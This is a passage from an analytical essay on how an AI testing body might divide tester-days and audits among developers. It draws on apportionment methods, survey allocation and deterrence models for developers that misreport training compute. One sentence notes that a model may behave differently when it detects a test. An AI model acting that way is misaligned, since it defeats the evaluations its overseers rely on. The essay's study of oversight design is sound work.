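Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how fast the number of models above a fixed compute threshold will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will rise from about 10 by 2026 to 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of about 60 and 500 for 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total compute that developers will spend on training, then divides it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

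The table shows Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the number of models released by the end of each year. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from those medians, of how many models would fall in the ambiguous band around 10^26 FLOP if models are spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) within each tenfold range.

| End of year | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^27 FLOP | In the band around 10^26 |
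|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 | 9 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 | 14 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 | 18 |

The number of borderline cases more than triples in three years, which is a lot of extra checking for a small office. But it grows much more slowly than the number of models over the threshold, because the largest training runs soon far exceed a fixed threshold and most new models then clear it by a wide margin. For a body with a fixed budget, the greater problem may therefore be that each model gets less testing. If it divided 1,000 tester-days equally among the new models over 10^26 FLOP, each would get 59 days in 2026 and 29 in 2028, even if every report were perfect.

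The forecasts are uncertain. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the number of models over 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 runs from 45 to 148. When they applied their method to 2020 to 2023, all the true counts fell within their 90% intervals, though some were close to the edge. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which is fairly complete near the frontier but misses many smaller models. Both also count models rather than companies. One company can own several of the models, so a testing body that divides its days among companies would face fewer borderline cases.

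Kumar and Manning also consider a line that moves with the frontier. If a rule covers every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028. Although they don't discuss it, a moving line also helps when everyone's report is wrong by the same factor, because the line shifts by that factor too and the error cancels again.

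The drawback is that every developer's treatment now depends on what the largest developer reports. In the example, a line at a quarter of the largest report would be at 12.5 units, with C above it and D below. If A, the largest developer, reported 30% too little, the line would drop to 8.75 and D would qualify for testing. If A reported 30% too much, the line would rise to 16.25 and C would lose all its testing, although its own report was accurate.

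### Whole audits

Some testing comes only in complete units. Suppose the testing body has enough people for ten audits of 100 tester-days each. Allocating them in exact proportion to compute would give developers A to E 5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 audits. The body has to round these figures so that they still add up to ten.

Legislatures have the same problem when they divide seats among states by population or among parties by votes. Mathematicians call it apportionment. Balinski and Young point out that the theory applies to any whole objects that must be divided in proportion to some number, such as judges or hospitals. They call a state's exact share before rounding its "quota".

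The most obvious solution is the largest-remainder method, which Alexander Hamilton proposed for the US House of Representatives. It rounds every exact share down, then gives the leftover audits to the developers with the largest remainders. Rounding down gives 5, 2, 1, 1 and 0 audits, which leaves one of the ten, and C and E are tied for it with remainders of 0.5. If either understates its compute by any amount, the other gets the last audit. For E, this decides whether it gets an audit or none. When the body can divide its days freely, a 1% error by C changes the effort spent on C by little more than a day, but under this method it changes it by 100 days.

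Real apportionments can be about this close. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) reports that New York lost a seat after the 2020 census and would have kept it with 89 more residents, out of 20.2 million. The paper cites projections that New York would have kept the seat if census response rates had not distorted the count. No rounding method avoids such cases entirely. Balinski and Young explain that as claims change, the allocation must switch at some point, and around that point an arbitrarily small change decides the result. The choice of method can determine where those points lie.

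### Why a growing developer can lose an audit

More strangely, the largest-remainder method can take a seat from a claimant whose claim has grown and give it to one whose claim has shrunk. *COMSOC Lecture 4* (Peters, 2025) gives an example with ten seats and three states, which works just as well with audits and developers. Claims of 145, 340 and 515 give exact shares of 1.45, 3.40 and 5.15, so the states get 2, 3 and 5 seats. If the claims change to 147, 338 and 465, the exact shares become 1.55, 3.56 and 4.89, and the states get 1, 4 and 5 seats, so the first state loses a seat to the second.

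This happens because of the third claimant. When its claim falls, the exact shares of the other two rise by the same percentage, so the larger share gains more in absolute terms. Its remainder then overtakes the smaller one's, and a seat moves to the larger claimant even though the relative size of the two hasn't changed. Gölz and colleagues describe a historical case. In the year after the 1900 census, Virginia grew by 1.1% and Maine by 0.7%, yet Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine. This is usually called the population paradox.

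This matters more when reports are unreliable. If the first two claims in Peters' figures stay at 145 and 340 and only the third falls to 465, the allocation is still 1, 4 and 5 audits. A developer that understates its compute by 10% would keep all five of its audits, while one of its competitors would lose an audit to another, even though both competitors reported accurately.

The method has two related faults. A developer can lose an audit when the budget grows. In 1880 the Census Office found that Alabama would get 8 seats in a House of 299 members but 7 in a House of 300. Adding a new developer can also shift audits among the existing ones. When Oklahoma joined the union in 1907, Congress added the five seats it was due, and the calculation then moved a seat from New York to Maine.

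### Divisor methods

A divisor method avoids all three faults. The testing body picks a divisor, which is roughly the amount of compute per audit, divides every report by it and rounds the results. If the total is above ten it raises the divisor, and if the total is below ten it lowers it. The historical methods differ only in how they round. In the example they give these results:

| Method | How it rounds | A | B | C | D | E |
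|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | Down | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Webster | To the nearest whole number | 5 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Hill | Up from the geometric mean of the two nearest whole numbers | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adams | Up | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The population paradox can't occur because every developer's report is divided by the same divisor. If reports change and one developer gains an audit while another loses one, the first developer's report divided by the divisor must have risen, and the second's must have fallen, so the first's report must have grown relative to the second's. A third developer's error can change the divisor, but it can't move an audit between two developers whose reports have stayed the same.

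Balinski and Young proved that divisor methods are the only ones with this property under some basic conditions, including homogeneity and treating claimants alike whatever their names. The proof requires at least as many seats as claimants and doesn't cover exactly three claimants.

However, a divisor method sometimes gives a developer at least one audit more or less than its exact share. A's exact share is 5, but Jefferson's method gives it 6 and Adams' gives it 4. The spread can be wider when there are more audits. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* has an example with 20 seats in which the largest claimant's exact share is 16.1, but it gets between 14 and 18, depending on the method.

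Gölz and colleagues proved, without the extra assumptions in earlier proofs, that no method can both avoid the population paradox and always give each claimant its exact share rounded up or down. Their proof used five claimants. *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible* (Varshney, 2026) shows that four are enough, in a short proof produced with the use of ChatGPT 5.6-Sol. The result leaves open whether the conflict remains when the number of seats is fixed, or when every claimant is guaranteed at least one seat. It also doesn't show how often problems would arise in practice.

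It seems fairly clear that a testing body should avoid a method that lets one developer's reporting error move an audit from one competitor to another, even if some allocations then miss the exact share by more than rounding. Those shares are calculated from reports with a 30% margin, so matching them to within one audit matters less. Balinski and Young made the same choice for legislatures. They had invented a method that stays within rounding and never takes a seat away when the House grows, but AMS's *Apportionment* recounts that they rejected it because it allows the population paradox.

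Choosing among the divisor methods is harder. Balinski and Young prefer Webster's, the only traditional method they find unbiased between large and small states. In the example, though, it leaves C and E tied, just as the largest-remainder method does. Hill's and Adams' methods favour small claimants and give every claimant at least one audit when there are enough audits. A testing body might want that, even though a legislature may see it as a bias.

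A lottery can also settle ties. Gölz and colleagues describe a scheme by Grimmett that puts the claimants in random order and lays their exact shares end to end on a number line, starting at a random point between 0 and 1. A claimant gets one seat for each whole number that falls in its stretch. In the example, C would have a 50% chance of a second audit, and E a 50% chance of its first. If C underreported its compute by 1%, its expected number of audits would fall from 1.5 to 1.49.

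The lottery has to come after the reports are final. Gölz and colleagues point out that a state could otherwise understate its population, wait for the draw and reveal the true figure only if that helped. A developer that could amend its report after the draw would have the same advantage, even though developers usually want fewer audits whereas states want more seats.

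## What a wrong share costs in missed problems

If developer A in the worked example reports only a third of its compute, it loses 250 tester-days under the proportional rule. How much that matters depends on what testers would have found in those days. Testers usually find more in their first days at a developer than in later ones, so a developer with plenty of testing can lose some of it with few additional problems missed. Two simple models quantify the effect of these diminishing returns.

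### Why extra testing finds less and less

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors select pieces of a company's AI research and question the people responsible, who must show without AI help that they understand the work. They argue that sampling can detect systematic failures with modest overhead.

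Suppose that 5% of the pieces would fail such an audit. The chance that audits of n randomly chosen pieces find no failure is then 0.95^n. Auditors need 14 audits for a 50% chance of finding at least one failure, 45 for a 90% chance, and 90 for a 99% chance. The first 14 audits therefore raise the chance of finding a failure by about 50 percentage points, and the last 45 raise it by nine.

These numbers don't depend on the developer's size, as long as the auditors examine only a small part of its work. A company that does ten times as much research still needs 45 audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure. But if auditors recognise a failure only half the time, 91 audits are needed.

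The same reasoning works for tester-days. Assume that each day has the same small chance, k, of finding a certain problem. After x days, the chance that the problem is still hidden is about e^(−kx). A testing body can count its losses in two ways:

- In the delay model, a hidden problem does harm until someone finds it, and the testers spread their x days evenly over the year. The average delay is proportional to 1/x, so doubling the effort halves the loss.
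- In the deadline model, all that matters is whether the testers find the problem before a certain date, such as the release of a model. The loss is then proportional to e^(−kx).

### The delay model and the square-root rule

Let w_i be developer i's harm weight, C_i^b. If a day of testing is equally effective everywhere, the total loss in the delay model is proportional to

w_1/x_1 + w_2/x_2 + … + w_n/x_n

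One more day at developer i reduces this sum by about w_i/x_i². If that reduction were larger at one developer than at another, the testing body could lower the sum by moving a day from the second to the first. The best division therefore makes w_i/x_i² the same for every developer, so x_i is proportional to the square root of w_i. For example, a developer whose problems matter four times as much should get twice as much testing.

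The best exponent for the power rule is therefore a = b/2. The square-root rule is right if harm grows in proportion to compute (b = 1), and the proportional rule if harm grows with the square of compute (b = 2).

Survey statisticians have used the same result for decades to decide how many people to interview in each group of a population. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the number should be proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers within it (Wright, 2014, *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*). Alexander Tschuprow had found the same rule in 1923. Each group adds its size squared times its variance, divided by its number of interviews, to the survey's error, so the total error has the same form as the loss above. Neyman's rule assumes that the standard deviations are known. Researchers often estimate them from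 a pilot study that they assume is large, but *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) points out that this assumption may not be realistic.

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) gives a related result for security screening. In its model, a population contains one wrongdoer, and the authorities know each person's probability of being the wrongdoer. Checkpoints pick people at random and do not remember whom they have already screened. If person i has probability p_i and receives a share q_i of the screenings, the average number of screenings needed to catch the wrongdoer is the sum of p_i/q_i. The best shares are again proportional to the square roots of the probabilities.

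Press also found that screening people in proportion to their probability works no better than ignoring the probabilities. In a population of N people, both methods take N screenings on average, because the proportional method keeps returning to the same innocent people. Similarly, in the example with five developers, the proportional rule and equal shares do equally badly if b = 1, although A gets 500 days under the proportional rule and 200 under equal shares.

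Scientific American's *Face Value* objected that the square-root method would need accurate probabilities, which are hard to get. A testing body has the same difficulty with harm weights. But its testers remember which developers they have visited, so its case for the square root depends on how harm builds up over time, not on wasted repeat visits.

### The deadline model and the logarithm

In the deadline model, one more day at developer i reduces the loss by about k × w_i × e^(−kx_i). Setting this equal for two developers gives

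x_i − x_j = ln(w_i / w_j) / k

The harm weights now determine the difference between the developers' testing days instead of the ratio. In the audit example, every 45 audits cut the chance of a miss by about 90%. If a missed problem is ten times as bad at A as at E, A should get 45 more audits than E, however many E gets. A developer with a very low weight may get no testing, because its first day would prevent less harm than an extra day at another developer. This kind of problem is studied in search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed from his work on submarine hunting for the US Navy in the Second World War.

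For the five invented developers, assume that 100 tester-days have a 50% chance of finding a problem. The best divisions of 1,000 days, rounded, are:

| Developer | Delay model, b = 1 | Deadline model, b = 1 | Delay model, b = 2 | Deadline model, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 | 374 | 500 | 519 |
| B | 215 | 242 | 200 | 255 |
| C | 186 | 200 | 150 | 172 |
| D | 152 | 142 | 100 | 55 |
| E | 107 | 42 | 50 | 0 |

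The models' allocations differ mainly for the smallest developers, and the differences also depend on the budget. With 2,000 days and b = 1, each developer would get 200 more days than in the table under the deadline model, so A would get 574 and E 242. Every developer's allocation would double under the delay model.

### How much tests of dangerous capabilities reveal

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a model specifically for AI testing that places danger on a single scale. A test can show that an AI system reaches a certain level, but a test that finds no danger doesn't prove the system is harmless. The highest level testers observe is therefore a lower limit on the true danger.

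The tests may be more sensitive at some danger levels than at others. If a system's true level is above a danger threshold, the chance that the tests miss this is e^(−S), where S is their sensitivity added up over all the levels between the threshold and the true level. If the sensitivity is 1 per unit of danger, the tests miss a system one unit above the threshold 37% of the time. They miss it 14% of the time if the sensitivity is 2, and 5% if it is 3.

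This is the deadline model's pattern. The same formula produces the delay model's pattern, because with constant sensitivity the testers underestimate the danger by close to 1/sensitivity on average. Both patterns also apply to tester-days if sensitivity grows in proportion to testing effort.

That is a strong assumption. Bova and colleagues do not measure how sensitivity depends on effort, and they describe sensitivity as difficult to estimate in such a young field. Spending more days on tests for mild dangers also does not reveal severe ones. Bova and colleagues find that testers should balance tests for severe dangers with tests close to the current estimated frontier. Testers could spend the right number of days on a developer and still pass its dangerous models if they tested for the wrong level of severity.

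### From misplaced days to excess loss

In the delay model, the cost of a wrong division has a simple formula. Let x_i* be the best number of days for developer i and x_i the number it actually gets. Then

excess loss = the sum over all developers of (x_i* − x_i)² / (B × x_i)

This follows from how Neyman split a survey's error into parts, which Wright reproduces. The only part that depends on the allocation is a sum of squares, which is zero when the allocation is optimal.

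Because the formula squares the gaps, small gaps add very little to the loss. If b = 1 and A underreports its compute by 30% under the square-root rule, its testing falls from 340 days to 301. That adds 39² / (1,000 × 301), or about 0.5%, to the loss. The other four developers get more days than they should, which adds another 0.2%.

In the delay model, doubling the budget halves the loss, so a body with an excess loss of 15% could offset it by increasing its budget by 15%, which is 150 tester-days in the example.

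The table gives the excess loss in per cent for the five developers when B to E report accurately.

| Harm weight | Rule | A reports accurately | A 30% too low | A at a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | Equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| b = 1 | Square-root | 0 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| b = 1 | Proportional | 15.4 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| b = 2 | Equal shares | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| b = 2 | Square-root | 13.2 | 20.5 | 43.1 |
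| b = 2 | Proportional | 0 | 3.2 | 33.3 |

Using the wrong exponent can easily waste more than a 30% reporting error does. If b = 1, the proportional rule wastes 15.4% with accurate reports, while the square-root rule wastes 0.7% when A's report is 30% too low. A would have to report only about a fifth of its compute before the square-root rule did as badly as the proportional rule does with accurate reports. If b = 2, the square-root rule is wrong and wastes 13.2% with accurate reports, slightly more than the 12.5% that the proportional rule wastes when A reports only half its compute. A testing body should therefore worry about b, which it can't learn from any report, at least as much as it worries about the accuracy of reports.

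The square-root rule moves fewer testing days than the proportional rule when a report is wrong, but it isn't always safer. With b = 2, it gives A too few days even when A reports accurately, and under-reporting reduces A's share further. If A reports a third of its compute, the excess loss reaches 43.1%, compared with 33.3% under the proportional rule.

An error can also help by accident. With b = 1, the proportional rule gives A 500 days when it should have 340, so underreporting moves A's allocation in the right direction. The excess loss would be lowest, at 3.9%, if A reported exactly half its compute. A body therefore can't judge the damage from the size of the error alone, though this is no reason to welcome false reports.

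### How quickly the cost grows

If the exponent is right and only one developer misreports, the formula becomes simpler. Let s be that developer's share with an accurate report, e its reporting error and m = e^a. The excess loss is

s × (1 − s) × (m + 1/m − 2)

For A under the proportional rule with b = 2, s is 0.5 and a is 1. A report that is 10% too low increases missed problems by 0.3%, one that is 30% too low by 3.2%, and one that is two-thirds too low by 33%. The largest of these errors is less than seven times the smallest, but the increase in missed problems is about 120 times as large. Over-reporting by a given factor has the same effect as under-reporting by that factor. Errors matter most for a developer with half the budget, because s × (1 − s) is largest when s is 0.5.

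This makes the European Commission's 30% margin look less worrying. If all five developers stay within it, the excess loss can't exceed 2.4% under the square-root rule with b = 1, or 9.9% under the proportional rule with b = 2, even when the errors fall in the worst possible pattern. Such errors can still move A's allocation by 150 days, but the testers would spend those days fairly usefully elsewhere. Gross understatement is more worrying, as is a rule that would allocate testing badly even if every report were accurate.

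Research on surveys and AI evaluation provides some support for this flat region around the best division. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper on business surveys, proves that such a region exists for compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation. It also finds that the usual half-and-half compromise is not always the most effective.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated 5,000 audits of an AI model's answers to a large set of exam questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, and in each audit they checked 200 answers to estimate the model's overall accuracy. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, 2.46 points with numbers proportional to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman's division. When the errors are squared to make them comparable with excess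 loss, the proportional division was only about 4% worse than Neyman's, while equal numbers were more than 250% worse because some groups contained very few answers. The simulation divided checks within one model's answers, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show what b is for AI developers.

### The same errors with a deadline

The deadline model is less forgiving of large errors. With b = 1 and a 50% chance of finding a problem in 100 days, the excess losses in per cent are:

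| Rule | A reports accurately | A 30% too low | A at a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 2.9 | 5.5 | 18.1 |
| Proportional | 9.1 | 1.4 | 12.3 |

Neither rule is exactly right here, and the proportional rule again does better when A under-reports. A threefold under-report now raises missed problems under the square-root rule by 18.1% instead of 6.9%, because each 100 days taken from A doubles the chance of missing its problem.

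This model can also score a threshold rule. The delay model can't, because it treats the loss at an untested developer as infinite. For the earlier threshold rule, with its line at 12 units, the excess loss is 25% when reports are accurate. It rises to 72% if C reports 30% too little and drops out of the tested group, and falls to 17% if D reports more than 12 units and joins it. This rule has no flat region, because a small reporting error at the line moves hundreds of days of testing.

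### Whole audits and the US House of Representatives

When audits can only be assigned in whole units, the delay model leads back to the problem of apportioning seats. Wright (2012) showed in *The Equivalence of Neyman Optimum Allocation for Sampling and Equal Proportions* that dividing a survey sample among groups is mathematically the same problem as dividing House seats among states.

The United States divides House seats among the states by Hill's method, known in American law as the method of equal proportions. Wright's *Lagrange's Identity and Congressional Apportionment* derives the method by minimising the sum, over all states, of population squared divided by seats. If audits replace seats and compute replaces population, that sum is the delay model's loss with b = 2. For b = 1, the testing body would apply the same method to the square root of each developer's compute.

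The procedure first gives every developer one audit, then assigns the rest one at a time. Increasing a developer's audits from m − 1 to m reduces the loss by w / ((m − 1) × m), where w is the developer's harm weight, so each audit goes to the developer with the largest reduction. Wright proves that this greedy procedure finds the best whole-number division, even when each recipient has its own minimum and maximum.

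In the example, ten audits are split among A to E as 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 if b = 2, and as 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 if b = 1. Calculating exact shares and rounding them can miss the best whole-number allocation. In Wright's example with three groups and ten interviews, the exact shares are 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64. The largest-remainder method rounds them to 5, 4 and 1, which gives about 2.5% more variance than 4, 4 and 2.

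A testing body that accepts the delay model can choose Hill's method over Webster's because it leaves less harm undiscovered. Wright notes that a slightly different criterion, minimising the sum of seats squared divided by population, leads to Webster's method. A legislature doesn't have undiscovered harm to compare, so it has to decide which criterion is fairer.

The procedure also shows why an error that moves a whole audit may add little to the total loss. With b = 2, A's fifth audit ranks only slightly above C's second, so if A underreports its compute by just over 5%, the audit goes to C. In the example this moves 100 tester-days but raises the total loss by only 1.2%, because the audit was worth nearly as much at C. A small error can move an audit only when the rule ranks two developers almost equally for it, which means the audit has a similar value at either one, provided the rule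 uses the right harm weights.

### Where the models could mislead

Both models so far assume that problems are equally hard to find at every developer. Press considers a version in which screeners sometimes fail to recognise the wrongdoer, and finds that people who are harder to recognise should get more of the screening. Survey designers likewise spend more on groups where each interview costs more. SAS's software manual *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* describes dividing each group's sample size by the square root of the cost of one interview. By this rule, if a test costs four times as much at one developer as at another, testers should run half as many there, which still means spending twice as much. For tests that come in whole units, *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints* (Wright, 2019) analyses a method for choosing where to spend next, one unit at a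 time.

The deadline model can give the opposite result. Suppose two developers have equal harm weights, but a 50% chance of finding a problem takes 100 days of testing at one and 200 at the other. With a budget of 200 days, the delay model gives 83 days to the developer that is easier to test and 117 to the harder one. The deadline model gives 133 to the easier one and 67 to the harder one. It gives the harder one nothing if the budget is 100 days or less, and gives it the larger share only if the budget is above 400 days. Access agreements partly determine how hard a developer is to test, so a testing body that had a small budget and followed the deadline model would send fewer testers to companies that obstructed them.

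Returns may also rise before they fall. Testers have to get access and learn how a company's systems work before they can find much. If this setup took 40 days at each developer, E's 50 days under the proportional rule would include only 10 days of useful testing. The formulas above would then apply only to the 800 days left after setup at all five developers. Some problems may stay hidden however long testers look, for example because a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Experiments with auditors and inspectors provide some evidence of how quickly returns fall in practice.

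Developers use similar methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so a problem found at one may exist at others. If all five had the same problems and learned of each one as soon as testers found it anywhere, only the total number of testing days would matter, and dividing those days wrongly would not cause testers to miss more problems. Shared problems therefore make misreporting less damaging, provided that testers can pass on what they find.

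The smooth harm weight C^b is more doubtful, and much of the case against threshold rules depends on it. Perhaps models below a certain size can't do serious harm. Suppose D and E are harmless and the weights of A, B and C are still proportional to compute. Any testing days spent on D and E are then wasted. In the delay model with accurate reports, the excess loss is 35% for the square-root rule and 26% for the proportional rule, but only 7% for a threshold rule that divides the days equally among A, B and C.

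A single possible catastrophe may outweigh everything else. If almost all the harm weight belongs to A, the best division gives A almost every day, and all the rules in the example are far from it. In the delay model, the proportional rule's loss is then twice the minimum with accurate reports, 2.4 times if A reports 30% too little, and four times if A reports only a third of its compute. Small errors, which otherwise add almost nothing to the loss, now matter because the excess loss, as a multiple of the minimum, equals the number of days A is missing divided by the number it gets. If the catastrophe would come from E instead, the proportional rule's loss is 20 times the minimum, even when every report is accurate.

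## Models of developers who misreport on purpose

The calculations so far took each reporting error as given, but a developer that misreports on purpose will choose an error that benefits it. Economists have modelled this choice for taxpayers, borrowers and people who claim benefits. Their models show how much checking is needed to deter misreporting, but they rely on assumptions about promises and penalties that a testing body may not be able to meet.

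### Which way a developer would lie

Testing takes up a developer's staff and computing power, can delay a release, and may expose problems the developer would rather not disclose. A developer concerned mainly with these drawbacks has a reason to underreport its compute. But testing may also bring a certificate that customers ask for, access to government contracts, or the prestige of being considered worth testing. A small developer that wants these benefits has a reason to overreport. In the worked example, the proportional rule would give E 95 tester-days instead of 50 if it reported twice its true compute. That is nearly enough for one AEF-1 evaluation by a team of five.

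The direction of misreporting determines which reports are worth checking. Low reports are suspicious if developers want less testing, and high reports are suspicious if they want more. Most of what follows assumes that developers want less, which seems more likely for the largest companies.

### Lower figures without a false statement

A developer can often lower its reported compute without stating anything untrue. Casper and colleagues warn that loose accounting rules allow such "creative compliance", and they describe several ways to do this besides leaving out a distillation parent.

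A developer could underreport its compute by choosing a convenient definition. Some training methods make the chips carry out many multiplications by zero, and the developer could leave these out on the grounds that the final model did not strictly need them. It could also split the work between two affiliates, so that one trains and publishes a base model and the other downloads it as a free resource and counts only the further training. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. They also suggest counting anything the developer itself released within, for example, six months before the project began. Affiliates with an informal arrangement might escape the partnership rule, and a developer could wait out the six months.

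A developer can also move work into an excluded category. For example, Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for work that only reduces risks to society, and a developer could label ordinary training as safety work to qualify. A developer can also actually reduce its compute by buying human-written data instead of generating data with a model. This raises its costs, which is one reason Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute.

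A fine for false information does little to deter any of this, because the developer may not have said anything false. The main remedy is better counting rules. The models below cover developers that knowingly report a wrong figure.

### The deterrence condition

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a decision in which people weigh the gain against the chance of conviction and the punishment, as Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article, recounts. Applied to a compute report, let g be the developer's gain from a false figure, p the chance that someone checks it, and F the penalty if the check exposes the lie. Lying is worth g − pF on average, so honesty pays if

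p × F > g

Suppose that each tester-day costs developer A 8,000 euros in staff time and delay. If A reports only a third of its compute under the proportional rule, it avoids 250 tester-days and saves 2 million euros. If A has a 10% chance of being checked and a check always detects the lie, the penalty has to exceed 20 million euros for lying to lose money on average. If a check detects the lie only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 40 million. If a check always detects the lie and the testing body then carries out the missed testing, A loses the savings when it is caught, so the penalty only has to exceed 18 million.

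The allocation rule affects how tempting it is to misreport. Under the square-root rule, the same lie saves A only 111 days, so a penalty of about 8.9 million euros would deter it. A threshold creates a much stronger temptation for a developer just above it. If the threshold is 12 units and C reports 12 instead of 15, C avoids all of its 333 days, worth 2.7 million euros. Under the proportional rule, the same false report would save C 26 days, or about 210,000 euros. The false report is also within the European Commission's margin, so C would probably face no penalty.

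Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets fines for giving false information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The maximum is 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 covers developers of general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, it allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

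A fine of 20 million euros is therefore possible only if the developer's turnover is at least 667 million. For a developer with a turnover below 500 million, the maximum fine is 15 million, so the chance of a check would have to exceed 13% to deter a lie worth 2 million. For one with a turnover of 20 billion, the maximum is 600 million, and a chance of one in 300 would be enough to deter the same lie.

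But a large company may gain far more from lying. If an earlier release were worth 100 million euros, the chance of a check would have to exceed 17% to deter lying, even with the maximum fine. The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so it may well impose less. A voluntary testing body can't fine anyone, so the only penalty is the developer's loss of reputation and goodwill.

### Checking the low reports

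The deterrence condition doesn't determine which reports to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied two people who agree to share a risk. One has an uncertain income, and the other can learn it only through costly verification. Before the income is known, they agree on what the first person will pay and which incomes to verify.

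When income is not verified, the payment must be the same for every income, because otherwise the first person would claim the income with the smallest payment. When income is verified, the payment plus the cost of verifying must be lower than that fixed payment, or the first person would never ask for verification. Townsend then shows that, under some conditions on costs and attitudes to risk, the best agreement requires verification only for incomes below a cut-off. A corporate bond works in much the same way. The company pays a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy, and creditors go through its books only if it does.

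The first step matters most for a testing body. If nobody checks reports and lying has no downside, the number of tester-days can't depend on the reports, because every developer would send in the smallest figure. The power rule has this weakness when there are no checks. An arrangement similar to Townsend's would give every developer the same large number of days, except that those that open their records to show that they are small would get fewer. His model assumes that both sides keep to the agreement and that verification never errs. Checks on compute reports do err, so a small developer could prove that it was roughly small, but perhaps not exactly how small.

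Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, apply a similar idea to tax. The tax authority announces that it will audit everyone who reports an income below a cut-off and nobody who reports more. People whose incomes are below the cut-off then tell the truth, because they are certain to be audited. People with higher incomes may report as little as the cut-off, but no less. Reinganum and Wilde show that such rules do at least as well as auditing everyone with the same probability. If taxes and fines are lump sums, these rules are the cheapest way to get truthful reports.

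An example with five developers shows the drawback. Suppose the testing body checks every report below 20 units. A can then report 20 instead of 50 without any risk of being checked, which reduces its testing from 500 days to 286 under the proportional rule. If harm grows with the square of compute, the excess loss is 22.5%. The testing body spends its checks on C, D and E, which all reported truthfully.

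The tax authority has the same problem. According to Caltech, it audits only people who have no reason to lie, so the audits bring in no extra money, but it has to keep auditing or the threat of an audit disappears. A testing body that found nothing wrong year after year would probably have trouble defending its cost.

### Random checks and the size of the penalty

Townsend also found that checking low reports at random can be better than checking all of them. He takes a case with two possible incomes, in which a person caught falsely claiming the low one loses everything. This penalty is severe enough to deter lying even when the chance of verification is somewhat below one, so the two sides save part of the cost of verification. The result doesn't contradict Reinganum and Wilde, because they compared cut-offs with random audits that ignore what people report, while Townsend's random checks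 apply to low reports.

Harsher penalties reduce the number of checks needed. In Townsend's model, the chance of a check could come arbitrarily close to zero if the loss from being caught could be made large enough. Caltech notes that, by the same logic, a truly efficient tax system would torture and hang cheats. Real penalties have limits, and in the Caltech models taxes and fines together can't exceed a person's income. For an AI developer, the limit may be political, since a government that depends on a company's cooperation could hesitate to impose a ruinous fine.

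Kim Border and Joel Sobel looked for the best tax system for an authority that can choose taxes, fines and audit probabilities and announce them in advance. According to Caltech, they found that the chance of an audit should fall as reported income rises within any class of taxpayers, and that people whose audits show they told the truth should get a rebate. Later theorists found that random audits with such rewards are optimal under quite general conditions. Border doubted that lawmakers would ever accept rebates, partly because honest people who weren't audited would get nothing. A testing body could offer a modest version by paying the developer's costs when a check confirms its report.

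### When the inspector can't make promises

All these results assume that the authority announces its policy and sticks to it. In inspection games, the inspector makes no such commitment and checks only when a check seems worthwhile, and the inspected party knows this.

Suppose that a check costs the testing body c and that exposing a false report is worth v to it. If the developer lies with probability q, a check brings in q × v on average. The developer is indifferent between lying and honesty when p × F = g, as before. Neither side has a reason to change its behaviour only if

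q = c / v and p = g / F

Suppose a check costs 50,000 euros and exposing a lie is worth 500,000. With the earlier gain of 2 million and penalty of 20 million, the developer lies 10% of the time and the body checks 10% of the time. If the developer lied less often, checks would cost more than they were worth, so the body would stop making them and lying would become profitable again.

Doubling the penalty halves the checking to 5% but leaves the lying at 10%. To reduce lying, the body has to make checks cheaper or gain more from exposing a lie. A believable promise to check 11% of the time would reduce lying far more. Lying would then cost a developer 2.2 million euros on average and gain it 2 million, so a developer that cares only about money would never lie.

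Caltech describes a tax model of this type by Michael Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde. Some taxpayers in the model always comply, and the rest lie if it pays. In the simplest version, an increase in the number of people willing to lie changes neither the number of audits nor the number of liars. Having more potential liars would lead to more audits, but more audits would make lying less attractive, and the two effects cancel out. Wilde concluded that the government should change the game instead of fine-tuning it, for example by getting more information from third parties.

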